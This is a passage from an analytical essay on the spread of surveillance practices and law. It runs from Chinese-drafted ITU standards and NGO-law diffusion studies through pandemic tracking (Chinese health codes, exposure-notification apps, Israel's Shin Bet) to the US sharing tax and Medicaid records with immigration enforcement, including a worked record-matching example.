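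In 2019 the *Financial Times* obtained leaked documents from this process. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* reports that the telecommunications companies ZTE and China Telecom and the camera maker Dahua were among those proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. *Cyber Week in Review* (2019), from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, says the companies hoped to open new markets in the developing world.

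The leaked proposals were drafts. They show what the companies wanted and that they tried to influence the ITU, but they do not show what its members later approved, how much the members changed the text, or which governments then used it.

An approved text would matter most in Africa, the Middle East and Asia, where governments often adopt ITU standards as policy. According to Biometric Update, African governments do this because they lack resources. A ministry without its own engineers may well copy a finished specification into its tender documents, and the companies that wrote the specification will then easily meet it.

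Wealthy democracies can largely ignore the ITU on this subject because their companies do much of their standards work in other bodies, including the IETF and 3GPP, which sets standards for mobile networks. Baark (2021) points out in *China's International Technology Standards Strategy and the Digital Silk Road* that American and European companies have long dominated standard-setting. Chinese manufacturers have had to pay to license Western inventions, so China has a commercial reason to write its own standards, apart from any interest in surveillance.

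### Measuring how laws spread

Most of the evidence so far concerns single cases. In *Illiberal Norm Diffusion*, Glasius, Schalk and de Lange (2020) studied many countries and measured how much they copied each other's laws restricting non-governmental organisations (NGOs). They chose laws because a government passes them openly but can deny what its police do, so a law is better evidence of what the government thinks it can justify.

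They recorded 11 types of restriction in 96 countries from 1992 to 2016, such as a requirement for official approval of foreign funding. They then asked whether governments were reacting to protests in nearby countries or following nearby countries' laws. In simplified form, their main model is

$$\log E[R_{i,t}] = \alpha_t + \beta \sum_j w_{ij} R_{j,t-1} + \gamma M_{i,t-1} + \delta x_{i,t}$$

Here *R* is the number of types of restriction in force in country *i* in year *t*, and the sum is the average number in nearby countries a year earlier. *M* measures mass protests in those countries, *x* covers domestic conditions such as autocracy and growth in the number of NGOs, and *α* accounts for worldwide changes from year to year.

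One additional restriction in a country's regional average was associated with twice as many restrictions in that country (a ratio of 2.00, with a standard error of 0.22). The ratio was 1.50 (standard error 0.16) when only countries within 950 kilometres counted as nearby. Mass protests abroad made no clear difference.

The researchers also tested whether countries adopted the same type of restriction as their neighbours. The clearest result was for special barriers to registering foreign-funded NGOs, which 34 countries adopted during the period. The estimate implies that when another tenth of a region's countries adopted such a rule, the remaining countries became about 30 per cent more likely to adopt it in a given year. The results for two other types of restriction depended on how the researchers defined a neighbour.

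The model allows for differences between years but not for every lasting difference between countries, so neighbours that share a legal tradition could look as if they were copying each other. Glasius and colleagues therefore also read 26 laws from the Middle East and Africa, and found close resemblances to foreign laws in 20 of them. Bahrain's 1989 law barred associations from receiving foreign money and required them to get permission to send money abroad, but let them send books and leaflets without permission. Oman adopted the same combination in 2000, followed by Qatar, Dubai and the United Arab Emirates. They probably did not each come up with such a specific exemption independently.

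The dates on which laws passed can still mislead about which country copied the other. Yemen probably copied its 2001 law from Egypt, even though Egypt didn't pass its very similar law until 2002. Egypt's parliament had first approved its text in 1999, but a court struck it down on procedural grounds.

Governments adapted useful provisions to fit their own legislation, and none copied a whole law. The researchers found that Brazil, Russia, India and China all adopted restrictions relatively late, so China was not the source of the trend. The average number of restrictions among democracies in the sample rose from 0.47 to 1.47, but this overstates the rise among all democracies because the sample excludes those that never adopted any.

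### An equivalent study of surveillance law

Researchers could do the same for surveillance by breaking laws into provisions, such as data localisation, compulsory online identity checks or permission for live facial recognition, and recording when each country first drafted and adopted each one. The sample would have to include countries that rejected these provisions. The study should also cover safeguards such as warrant requirements, because norms can shift towards limiting surveillance.

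Geography would not be enough as a measure of contact. A model that pits the main explanations against each other might look like this:

$$\log h_{i,k,t} = \alpha_{k,t} + \rho_N N_{i,k,t-1} + \rho_C C_{i,k,t-1} + \rho_D D_{i,k,t-1} + \beta x_{i,t}$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which country *i* adopts provision *k*. *N* is the share of its neighbours that already have the provision. *C* measures the country's ties to China, such as police training or network contracts, and is zero until China has the provision. *D* measures its ties to democracies that have the provision. *x* covers domestic pressures such as terrorism and crime, and *α* captures worldwide shocks such as cheaper cameras. If *ρ_D* were large and *ρ_C* close to zero, democracies would be the more likely source of the precedents.

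Copying is harder to trace in surveillance than in NGO law because police often start using a tool before any law mentions it. The first statute may regulate a practice that is already ten years old. A study of copying would need procurement records as well as laws, and governments keep many of those records secret.

### Labels on AI-generated content

China regulated AI-generated content early, so AI rules seem a promising place to look for Chinese influence. In November 2019 it issued rules requiring conspicuous labels on faked audio and video online. Broader rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated or AI-altered media, took effect in January 2023. More detailed rules, in force since September 2025, require both a label that people can see or hear and one hidden in the file's metadata.

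Democracies adopted similar rules. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. California's AI Transparency Act, passed the same year, covers large providers and also combines visible and hidden labels. South Korea's labelling requirements took effect in January 2026.

The order of events gives little support to the idea that California and the European Union copied China's rules on deepfakes. California's first deepfake law, which restricted unlabeled deceptive videos of election candidates, passed in October 2019, a month before China issued its rules. Both took effect on 1 January 2020. The European Commission proposed its disclosure duty for deepfakes in April 2021, nine months before China published its draft rules on deep synthesis.

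A common cause explains the timing of the labelling laws better than copying does. Convincing face-swap videos began to spread online in late 2017, and image generators and chatbots came into wide use in 2022. Labels were an obvious remedy for governments worried about fraud and fake news. The technical method also had a shared source, a standard for recording a file's origin in its metadata that Adobe, Microsoft and other companies had been developing since 2021. China's early rules may still have reassured some legislators elsewhere that labelling was feasible, but the similarity of the laws is not evidence that they did.

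The Chinese rules differ most in how they treat users. Providers of deep synthesis services must verify their users' real identities. If a user asks for a file without a visible label, the provider may supply it but must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. The hidden label contains the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. These duties could help the authorities trace a satirical video to the person who made it. California's hidden label also identifies the provider and the content, but its law does not require companies to verify users' identities. Chinese influence would be much more plausible if a democracy added compulsory identity checks to its labelling law, although South Korea's old real-name rule could also be the precedent.

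## Pandemic controls: a test of whether democracies follow China

On 23 January 2020, the Chinese government sealed off Wuhan, a city of eleven million people. Italy locked down nationwide on 10 March and Britain on 23 March. The pandemic is the clearest test of whether democracies follow China, because China acted first, governments everywhere were watching, and most democracies had to decide within weeks. China also built a digital tracking system that February, so democracies could have copied its surveillance as well as its lockdowns.

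### How restrictions spread

*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) tracks when 36 OECD members closed schools, closed workplaces, cancelled public events, restricted movement or ran information campaigns nationwide between 15 January and 30 March 2020. Four of these five measures reached about 80 per cent of the countries within two weeks in March, although the countries' outbreaks, hospitals and populations differed widely.

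Their model estimates how quickly a country adopts each measure:

$$h_{i,j}(t) = h_0(t)\,\exp(\beta_1 N_{i,j,t} + \beta_2 D_i + \gamma x_{i,t})$$

*h* is the rate at which country *i* adopts measure *j*, and *t* is the number of days since the country's first confirmed case. *N* counts earlier adoptions of the measure in the same region, *D* is a democracy score from 0 to 100, and *x* covers deaths, hospital beds, population density and other domestic conditions.

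Each additional adopter in the region raised the rate of adoption by 32 per cent (hazard ratio 1.32, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.13 to 1.54). Each additional point on the democracy scale lowered it by 6 per cent, a result that is only just significant. Over nine points, the standard deviation in the sample, that compounds to a reduction of about 43 per cent. A country's own death rate was a poor predictor of adoption.

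More democratic countries were slower to act but responded more strongly when their neighbours acted. The rounded estimates imply that one more adopter nearby made almost no difference to a country with a democracy score of 60, but raised the adoption rate by about 38 per cent at a score of 83, the sample average, and by about 50 per cent at 90.

These results are hard to interpret because neighbouring countries share epidemics. Officials in Vienna could see hospitals filling up in Lombardy before many Austrians had died, and might have closed schools for that reason whatever Italy's government did. The results held when Sebhatu and colleagues allowed for the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic on 11 March, but these countries shared other shocks too. *The value conflict between freedom and security* adds that national pandemic plans already included school closures, so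 two countries that closed their schools may have been following their own plans.

*Decision-Making in the Dark* (2025) covers OECD countries up to 2022. According to *Policy emulation and government intervention*, a summary of the paper by the free-market foundation ECAEF, a rise in neighbours' restrictions had about twice the effect on a government's own restrictions as a comparable rise in deaths at home. Governments copied the countries closest to them, not the ones that had contained the virus best, which points to emulation more than learning. They were also much more likely to copy tighter rules than looser ones. Well-governed countries copied less. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding about democracies, since a country can be democratic and badly administered.

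China does not belong to the OECD, so neither study can show whether its example started the chain.

### From Wuhan to London by way of Italy

Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, led the team whose March 2020 forecasts helped persuade the British government to lock down. That December, he told *The Times* that British advisers had watched China's lockdown and assumed that only a communist one-party state could get away with it. "And then Italy did it," he said. "And we realised we could."

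China gave advisers the first evidence that a lockdown could suppress the virus, and Italy then showed them that a European electorate would tolerate one. An Imperial College London news item titled *Neil Ferguson* quotes him as saying that lockdowns could be effective "as we'd seen in Italy and China".

This is some of the best evidence for the strong claim, since a Chinese practice changed what advisers in a mature democracy thought a government could do. But it is one adviser's recollection nine months later, and thinking a policy possible is different from thinking it proper. British ministers kept defending the lockdown as temporary and exceptional, as one would expect if the norm against confining healthy people still held. Britain might also have locked down without China's example once its own hospitals began to fill, though probably later.

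### Health codes and exposure notification

China's health codes began as a way to get people back to work. According to Cong's *From Pandemic Control to Data-Driven Governance*, the city of Hangzhou asked the technology company Alibaba for an app on 6 February 2020, and it was running within four days. Within weeks, more than 200 cities reportedly had similar systems.

A resident registered through Alipay or WeChat, the payment and messaging apps that most people already had. She entered her name, identity number, address, state of health and recent travel. The system combined her answers with records from hospitals, transport operators and phone companies, estimated her risk, and gave her a coloured QR code. Green let her move freely, yellow meant a week of quarantine, and red meant two weeks. She had to show or scan the code to board the metro or enter her housing compound, and the scans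 recorded her movements. No law specifically required her to register, but she could hardly buy groceries without a code.

China's color-code system estimated how likely it was that someone had met an infected person, which Cong argues was not really contact tracing. Nobody outside could inspect the data and rules it used, so a person with a red code had no way to prove it wrong. The New York Times' *In coronavirus fight, China gives citizens a color code, with red flags* reported that the Alipay version appeared to share information with the police. The newspaper's analysis, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, found that each scan seemed to send the person's location to the system's servers.

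Apple and Google released a very different design in May 2020. *On the Interoperability of Decentralized Exposure Notification Systems* (2020) describes how it works:

1. Each phone creates a new key every day and uses it to generate identifiers that change every 15 minutes. It broadcasts them over Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal.
2. Phones nearby store the identifiers they receive.
3. If someone tests positive, the health authority issues a one-time code that lets that person upload the daily keys from about the past two weeks.
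4. Other phones regularly download the uploaded keys and check them against the identifiers they have stored. A phone that finds a risky match warns its owner.

Suppose two strangers sit together on a bus on Monday, and one of them tests positive on Thursday. With the Apple and Google system, the other passenger's phone alerts her, and the authorities do not learn that the two met. With a health code, a government system classifies her as a risk or not, identifies her by name, and can keep her off the next bus.

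A Bluetooth app can also collect contacts centrally. Hoepman (2020), in *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework*, notes that an app could instead upload the identifiers that an infected person's phone has *received*. If the authorities can link these identifiers to names, they have a list of everyone that person met.

The idea of a health code reached Western policymakers. CSIS's *China's Novel Health Tracker* called it an "area of real success" that might have uses in other countries. Yet Germany, Italy and Switzerland chose Apple and Google's design for their apps, and Britain switched to it in June 2020 after trying to build a centralised app. France kept a central server, but its app did not assign people colours or confine them to their homes.

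These choices are weaker evidence of democratic norms than they seem, because Apple and Google controlled what apps could do on phones. Britain's first app worked badly on iPhones, partly because Apple restricts how apps use Bluetooth in the background. *A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (2020) found that the teams behind some centralised apps were already exploring a move to Apple and Google's system that June. Without these limits, more governments might have kept central databases.

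Democracies came closest to China's health codes in 2021, when France, Italy and others began requiring people to show a QR code to enter restaurants. The checks looked much like China's, but the European certificate recorded a vaccination, test or recovery instead of a risk score, and a phone could verify it without sending the customer's location to a central server. Countries had long asked travellers for proof of vaccination against yellow fever, so the idea need not have come from China.

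### Israel's security service

Israel departed furthest from the Apple and Google design. In March 2020 its government ordered the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, to find people who had been near confirmed patients. The service used a secret phone-tracking system known as "the Tool", which it already had for counter-terrorism. The people it identified received text messages ordering them to isolate.

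Israel's Supreme Court ruled on 26 April 2020 that the tracking programme needed a law explicitly authorising it (Chachko, 2020, *The Israeli Supreme Court Checks COVID-19 Electronic Surveillance*). That July, parliament passed a law letting the government authorise the tracking for up to 21 days at a time, and the government kept renewing the authorisation. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) argues that having the tracking tool available weakened the incentive to develop a civilian alternative.

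In March 2021 Israel's High Court restricted the secret service's phone tracking to patients who refused to say whom they had met. About 40 per cent of the isolation messages had proved unjustified on examination, in some cases because the tracking wrongly recorded people on different floors of a building as close contacts. Justice Isaac Amit wrote that Israel was "the only Western democracy" to have used its secret service against the virus (Michigan Public, 2021). Parliament then ended the programme altogether, according to *Israeli High Court Orders Gov’t to Minimize Cellular Network-Based Tracking* (Ravia and Hammer, 2021). The government revived it for the Omicron variant that November, but the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Collapsed Bridge Loan* reports that the tracking stopped after five days for lack of support in parliament.

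The Tool was a security system before the government borrowed it for public health during the pandemic, but people can easily get the direction of reuse wrong. *Police seize on COVID-19 tech to expand global surveillance* (Burke, Federman and colleagues, 2022) describes a text message that a young man serving coffee in Jerusalem's Old City received in 2021. It accused him of violence at the al-Aqsa Mosque and said, "We will hold you accountable." Civil rights lawyers estimate that hundreds of people received it. The pandemic may have made the Tool's use more familiar, but neither the pandemic nor China created the capability.

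South Korea also had its own precedent. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, its parliament expanded the powers that health officials later used to trace COVID-19 patients through phone locations and card payments.

### Singapore's tracing data

Singapore usually does not count as a full democracy. The American organisation Freedom House rates it "partly free", the research project V-Dem has classified it as an electoral autocracy, and its Polity score is −2.

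Singapore's TraceTogether app, launched in March 2020, kept a list of Bluetooth contacts on the phone. Unlike the Apple and Google system, it let the health ministry decode the list once a patient had handed it over. The government published the source code and promised to use the data only against the virus. In January 2021 the government admitted that police had already used the data in a murder investigation. It apologised, as Fortune (2021) reported, but then passed a law allowing police access.

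The law limited that access to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, kidnapping and terrorism, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021). Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (2022) says police had requested the data only once, for that first murder case. The government broke its promise but seems to have used the new power very little.

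Australia's COVIDSafe app is a documented case of a mature democracy copying a surveillance tool from a government that is not one. Australia based the app on Singapore's design in April 2020. The next month its parliament added a safeguard that the original lacked, making it a crime for anyone, including police, to use the data for almost anything except contact tracing.

Police in mature democracies also used pandemic data in investigations. In Western Australia they obtained records from a check-in app during a murder investigation, and the state parliament banned the practice in June 2021. Later that year, police in the German city of Mainz used a restaurant check-in app to look for witnesses to a death. They had no legal basis for this, and prosecutors apologised. After a similar disclosure in Singapore, the government legalised police use of such data.

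### Red codes for bank depositors

In April 2022, four rural banks in China's Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. That June, when depositors set out for Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest, their health codes turned red. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reports that the authorities counted 1,317 people affected, 446 of them already in the city. One woman hundreds of kilometres away in Qingdao said her home city's code had turned red too, although she had not travelled.

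In early 2020, Chinese cyberspace authorities had said that nobody should use pandemic data for other purposes (Zhong, 2022, *China's COVID Apps*). After an outcry in the national press, the Communist Party's disciplinary body punished five Zhengzhou officials and said that two of them had ordered the change without authorisation. One of the five ran a department for "stability maintenance", the party's term for preventing unrest. The announcement did not explain how officials had obtained the banks' customer lists.

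The case shows how easily a health code can become a tool for stopping protests. Officials already had a database of identities and a way to restrict movement, so they needed only a list of names. They could not have done this with the Apple and Google system, because it had no central record of users and could not bar anyone from a train. But the punishments suggest that a norm against such misuse existed in China, at least once the public had noticed.

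### What governments kept

Most democracies lifted their movement restrictions during 2021 and 2022 and shut down their tracing apps. The EU's certificate scheme expired in June 2023. Singapore's government also shut down TraceTogether and deleted its data, apart from records used in a murder case.

China's record on dismantling its pandemic tracking is mixed. The national travel-tracking app closed on 12 December 2022, days after the government abandoned its zero-Covid policy. Guangdong province said it had deleted its health-code data, but Cai's *What does China plan to do with mountain of personal health code data* found that some other regions planned to keep theirs. The city of Wuxi announced that it had destroyed a billion records and closed 40 apps, according to Sixth Tone's *Citing Privacy, Wuxi Deletes 1 Billion Pieces of COVID-19 Data*, but CNN could not verify the deletion.

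Shanghai kept its health code and gave it new uses. By December 2025 it had 88 million users, who could use it for the metro, medical insurance, government services and entry to Legoland (Zhu, 2025, *Shanghai's Suishenma Digitalizes City Life*). Hangzhou proposed a similar permanent health app in 2020 but withdrew the plan within a month in the face of widespread public scepticism (The Diplomat, 2020).

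### How far an emergency can stand for ordinary times

Democracies copied restrictions on movement from one another, and at least some of their advisers had learned from China that these could work. They did not copy China's central health code, even though they knew about it and were under the same pressure. A lockdown needs little more than police and public consent. A health code also needs linked records, a national identity number and apps that nearly everyone uses, so some democracies could not have built one quickly.

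Democracies probably copied each other faster during the pandemic than they do in ordinary times. In March 2020, a government that waited risked blame for thousands of deaths. A city council considering facial recognition rarely faces such pressure to act quickly, so opponents have time to organise.

The pandemic case may also exaggerate how readily democracies give up such measures. Everyone felt the effects of a lockdown, so voters had a strong reason to want it over, whereas most people hardly notice a camera network. Israel's courts and parliament reviewed the phone tracking repeatedly because it was controversial and the law authorising it was temporary. An ordinary police contract may prompt no public debate and have no expiry date.

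Italy's role matters outside emergencies too, because a democracy that would never cite China may readily cite another democracy that has already adopted the same practice. A statistical model that separates a country's ties to China from its ties to other democracies would probably show Britain's lockdown as the result of Italy's influence alone.

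## How routine government records are turned into surveillance

China's health codes worked because the authorities could already connect hospital, travel and phone records to an identity number. Every modern government keeps similar records on nearly everyone, since it needs them to collect taxes, pay for health care and license drivers. A democracy could use these records for surveillance without buying anything from China, and often without collecting anything new.

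The United States is the most important current case. Since 2025, its federal government has given tax and health records to immigration officers, after telling people for years that it would not. Lawsuits have made many of the internal documents public, so outsiders can follow the transfers in unusual detail.

### Why dull data matter

Routine government records become dangerous when an agency links them. The agency can then answer questions that none of the original collectors could, such as which people with expired visas live within a mile of a given car park. A single record rarely looks dangerous to the person providing it. A clinic, for example, needs a patient's address to send her letters, and she has no reason to refuse. After a few hundred such forms, people stop thinking about them and accept a new question without complaint if it seems only slightly more intrusive than the last.

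In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed how much linking can add. She bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, and compared it with hospital records from which a state agency had removed the names. Birth date, sex and postcode were enough to pick out the governor's medical file. Sweeney later estimated that those three details identify 87 per cent of Americans uniquely. (A 2006 recalculation put it at 63 per cent.)

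*Engineering Global Consent* (2019), Samantha Hoffman's report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that the Chinese Communist Party gets much of its data from services that people use because they find them useful. Its main example is GTCOM, a translation-technology company that the party's propaganda department controls. Customers used GTCOM to translate text, and the company said it collected about ten terabytes of data a day. Anyone who looked only for cameras and spyware would miss this kind of source. The report has better evidence of what GTCOM could collect than of what the party did with the data.

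The argument is easy to overstate, because an address endangers a person only if somebody wants to find them. A government can also use the same linked files to pay a benefit without requiring people to apply, or to contact patients who have missed a cancer screening.

### From a form to a front door

The first step, collecting the records, is usually uncontroversial. States run Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, but the federal government pays much of the bill, so it has an ordinary reason to want a list of members. The California Department of Health Care Services has to send it a monthly report with every member's name, address, date of birth, immigration status and Social Security or Medicaid number.

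An agency that wants to use the list for something else must match it with its own files. If both sides hold the same identity number, this is simple. Otherwise a program has to judge whether two similar records describe one person. Two Canadian government statisticians, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, set out the standard method in 1969. In simplified form, when an agency looks for one person in a register of *N* people, the odds that a given record is the right one are

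$$\frac{P(\text{same person})}{P(\text{different people})} \approx \frac{1}{N}\times\frac{m_1}{u_1}\times\frac{m_2}{u_2}\times\cdots$$

Here *m* is the chance that a field, such as the surname, agrees when both records belong to the same person, and *u* is the chance that it agrees by coincidence. For a field that disagrees, the ratio is (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*).

Suppose an agency is looking for a woman called Maria Lopez in a register of 10 million people and finds a Lopez with the right birth date but a different address. One person in 100 has that surname, and one in 25,000 has that birth date. Clerks record the surname consistently 95 per cent of the time and the birth date 96 per cent of the time. A matching surname is therefore 95 times as likely if the record is hers as if it is someone else's, and a matching birth date is 24,000 times as likely. People move, so the address differs in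 40 per cent of true matches, compared with nearly all false ones, for a ratio of about 0.4. Multiplying the starting odds of about one in 10 million by these three ratios gives odds of 0.09, or a probability of roughly 8 per cent that the record is hers. The probability is low because about four other people in the register share her surname and birth date.

If the first name also agrees, and one person in 100 is called Maria, the probability rises to about 89 per cent. Even this is probably too high, because the formula treats the fields as independent, and a community with many Lopezes is likely to have many Marias too. Mistaken matches will therefore be more common in groups that share a small number of names.

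Once the agency has matched the records, it may have four addresses for Maria Lopez, and a program scores them. An address from last month's clinic visit would normally score higher than one from a three-year-old tax return. An address would also normally score higher if it appears in several sources rather than one.

Once the files are linked, investigators can search them. Techdirt's *How Palantir Is Mapping Everyone’s Data For The Government* (2025), by the data governance researcher Nicole Bennett, describes Gotham, a platform from the American data-analysis company Palantir. Gotham breaks each agency's files into small pieces and connects those about the same person, place or event. An investigator can search for a trait, such as a tattoo or an immigration status, and get a list of people who have it. Checks across separate systems that once took weeks now take hours or less.

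Finally, an officer goes to an address marked on a map. The marker is based on several uncertain judgments about names, dates and old forms, and the officer may have no way to tell a strong match from a weak one.

### How many flags are right

A matching rule can be very accurate and still send officers to the wrong people much of the time. Imagine a country of 10 million people and a rule that finds 99 per cent of the people the government is looking for. It wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. If the government is looking for *n* people, the share of flags that are right is

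$$\frac{0.99\,n}{0.99\,n + 0.001\,(10{,}000{,}000 - n)}$$

| People sought | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 49,500 | 9,950 | 83% |
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 9,995 | 33% |

The number of wrong flags hardly changes with the number of people the government is looking for, because almost everybody in the country is not one of them. If it is looking for about 10,000 people, half the flags are wrong. If it narrows its search from all visa overstayers to the few it considers dangerous, a larger share of its flags will be wrong, even though the software is the same. It can also make the system look better just by looking for more people.

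To act on fewer wrong flags, the agency can tighten the rule or check each flag first, ideally by asking the person. Cutting wrong flags to 0.01 per cent of the other residents would bring the share of correct flags in the smaller search back to 83 per cent, though a stricter rule usually misses more of the people sought. American law has required agencies to check flags since 1988, but only for certain kinds of matching.

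### American law and the order on "information silos"

The Privacy Act of 1974 is the basic American law on federal records. An agency must publish a notice describing each system of records, keep only information relevant to its work, and let people see and correct their own files. It may not disclose a record without written consent unless an exception applies, but two of the exceptions are broad. An agency can disclose records for a "routine use" that it has announced and that is compatible with the purpose for which it collected them, or for law enforcement if the head of the requesting agency asks in writing. The Act also covers only citizens and lawful permanent residents, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in *California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2025).

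Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act in 1988, after federal agencies had spent a decade comparing payrolls with welfare rolls to catch fraud. Agencies that run a matching programme need a written agreement and the approval of an internal board. Before they cut anyone's benefits, they must verify the match independently and give the person notice and time to contest it. But the Act's definition of a matching programme mainly covers checks on benefit claims, the recovery of overpayments, and federal payrolls. A search for the addresses of people to deport may therefore fall outside the Act, even though a mistake could harm someone more than losing a welfare payment would.

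On 20 March 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order titled "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos". He told agency heads to share more data with each other and to give federal officials designated by him or them full and prompt access to unclassified records. They had 30 days to withdraw internal guidance that hindered this. He also told them to obtain data from state programmes that receive federal money.

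Fraud is a serious reason for such an order. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, had estimated the year before that the government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. Auditors had for years recommended more data sharing. The order applied only as far as the law allowed, so it could not override an act of Congress. But much of the protection for American records came from the agencies' own manuals and habits, which a president can change.

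### Tax records

Tax returns have more protection than most records. President Nixon's White House tried to use them against people on its "enemies list", and in 1976 Congress made them confidential by default. One exception lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) share information with officials investigating a crime unrelated to tax. As Judge Edwards (2026) explained in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, the request must state the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years, the legal basis for the investigation and the reasons the information is relevant. Only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation may receive it. The IRS had long interpreted this exception narrowly, and under its manual, requests for addresses alone were invalid.

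Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for personal data three times in 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reconstructed the events from government records in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025). In February ICE requested addresses, Social Security numbers, relatives and internet data for about 700,000 people with deportation orders, and the IRS refused. In April the two agencies signed an agreement on how to handle future requests. In June ICE requested information on its "full alien population" of over seven million, and an ICE official wrote that "the primary goal" was "to enrich" the agency's data with recent addresses. The IRS refused again, partly because ICE had not explained how the information was relevant to any criminal case.

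ICE then asked the IRS for the last known addresses of 1.28 million people. To satisfy the rule about direct involvement, ICE named one employee as personally engaged in more than a million investigations. The official in charge of the legal review told IRS staff to send nothing without approval. Treasury officials directed the staff to a different reviewer, who approved the request the same day. On 7 August the IRS sent addresses for about 47,000 people.

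The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) gives the exact number as 47,289, less than 4 per cent of those requested, and describes how they were matched. For nine in ten of them, a program compared the name and tax number in ICE's file with IRS records. For the address, it checked only that ICE's field contained a five- or nine-digit number, as a stand-in for a postcode. Some entries read "Unknown Address". The IRS estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of the disclosures had such defects.

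Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses* quotes the judge's remark that "Don't Care 12345" would have passed as an address. These defects matter because an agency that must already have a person's address cannot easily use tax files to find people it has lost track of. They don't mean that the IRS identified the wrong people, since a name and a tax number together are fairly reliable.

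The appeals court in Washington has issued two rulings that do not conflict, because one concerns the agreement between the agencies and the other concerns how they carried it out. In February 2026, Judge Edwards and two colleagues refused to block the agreement because the law allows the IRS to disclose an address in response to a valid request. They did not consider what the agencies had done under it. On 8 September, another panel upheld an order blocking the procedure the agencies had used. Raymond (2026), in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*, reports that the government complained the order hindered law enforcement. "But that's a gripe with Congress, not the court," wrote Judge Cornelia Pillard. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the judges also warned that officials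 who wilfully disclose tax information unlawfully face steep civil and criminal penalties.

The government argued that the plaintiffs had not shown real harm because the sharing had not directly obstructed the core activities of the group that sued (Bloomberg Government, *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error*, 2026). Its lawyer also relied on the February ruling, which found that the agreement was not a final decision that judges could review. Judge Patricia Millett replied that the IRS's own description of its matching was the "rubber meets the road document" (Bloomberg Government, *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*).

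In February, a separate court in Massachusetts had barred ICE from using the addresses it already held, and the government appealed. At the October hearing, judges suggested that the government's reading of the exception could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

Some taxpayers reacted before any of these rulings. The Center for Taxpayer Rights, which gives free tax advice to people on low incomes, told the court that interest in its services had fallen significantly, and the judge accepted this. This is some evidence against the idea that people get used to data collection. They may accept it only until they learn of a new use that could hurt them.

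### Medicaid records

The Medicaid transfers are a clear example of function creep. The Economic Policy Institute's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency* notes that officials had explicitly told applicants their information would not be used for immigration enforcement. The federal Medicaid agency nevertheless signed a data-sharing agreement with ICE in July 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in an August order, *CA v. HHS* (2025), that ICE mainly wanted the current addresses of people in the country unlawfully, but that the agreement appeared to give it access to all information about every Medicaid patient, including citizens.

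After a group of states sued, Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the sharing because the agencies had not explained why they were abandoning their old policy. They then wrote an explanation, and in December he let part of the plan go ahead. The government relied chiefly on a law that entitles immigration authorities to any federal record of the "identity and location of aliens". It also argued that unlawfully present immigrants' interest in the old policy deserved "little to no weight". Chhabria called the agencies' documents "hardly masterpieces" but found their reasoning sufficient to justify sharing basic details.

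For the 22 states in the lawsuit, ICE could receive five items about people unlawfully in the country: citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth, and Medicaid number. It could not receive medical records or any data about citizens or permanent residents. If the Medicaid agency could not separate the permitted data from the rest, it could not share any of the data.

Both sides claimed a partial success. *Basic Medicaid data can be shared with ICE* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent agency, called the decision "a victory for the rule of law and American taxpayers". Axios' *Trump administration can share certain Medicaid information with ICE, judge rules* (2025) reports that the California attorney general's office said it was disappointed but "gratified" that the judge had protected health data and people with lawful status.

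The agencies exceeded those limits. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) describes two improper transfers in January 2026. One file, on refugees in Minnesota, included American citizens. The other, sent on 7 January, covered millions of people, many of them in the country legally. The states returned to court in March, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Improper Sharing of Medicaid Data with ICE*. *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* (Adlin, 2026) reports that the government agreed at a hearing on 30 April to temporarily stop using the states' data, and in late May Chhabria paused the sharing.

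In July, officials admitted that the Medicaid agency had mistakenly sent ICE the same file on millions of people again. ICE deleted it, searched more widely a day later, and found that half a dozen users still had copies from January. An ICE official told the court he could not be sure the agency had found every version. ICE had also given the file to Palantir. When the states asked how the government knew Palantir had deleted it, officials answered that ICE had shared the file in a Microsoft Teams chat and that it was no longer there.

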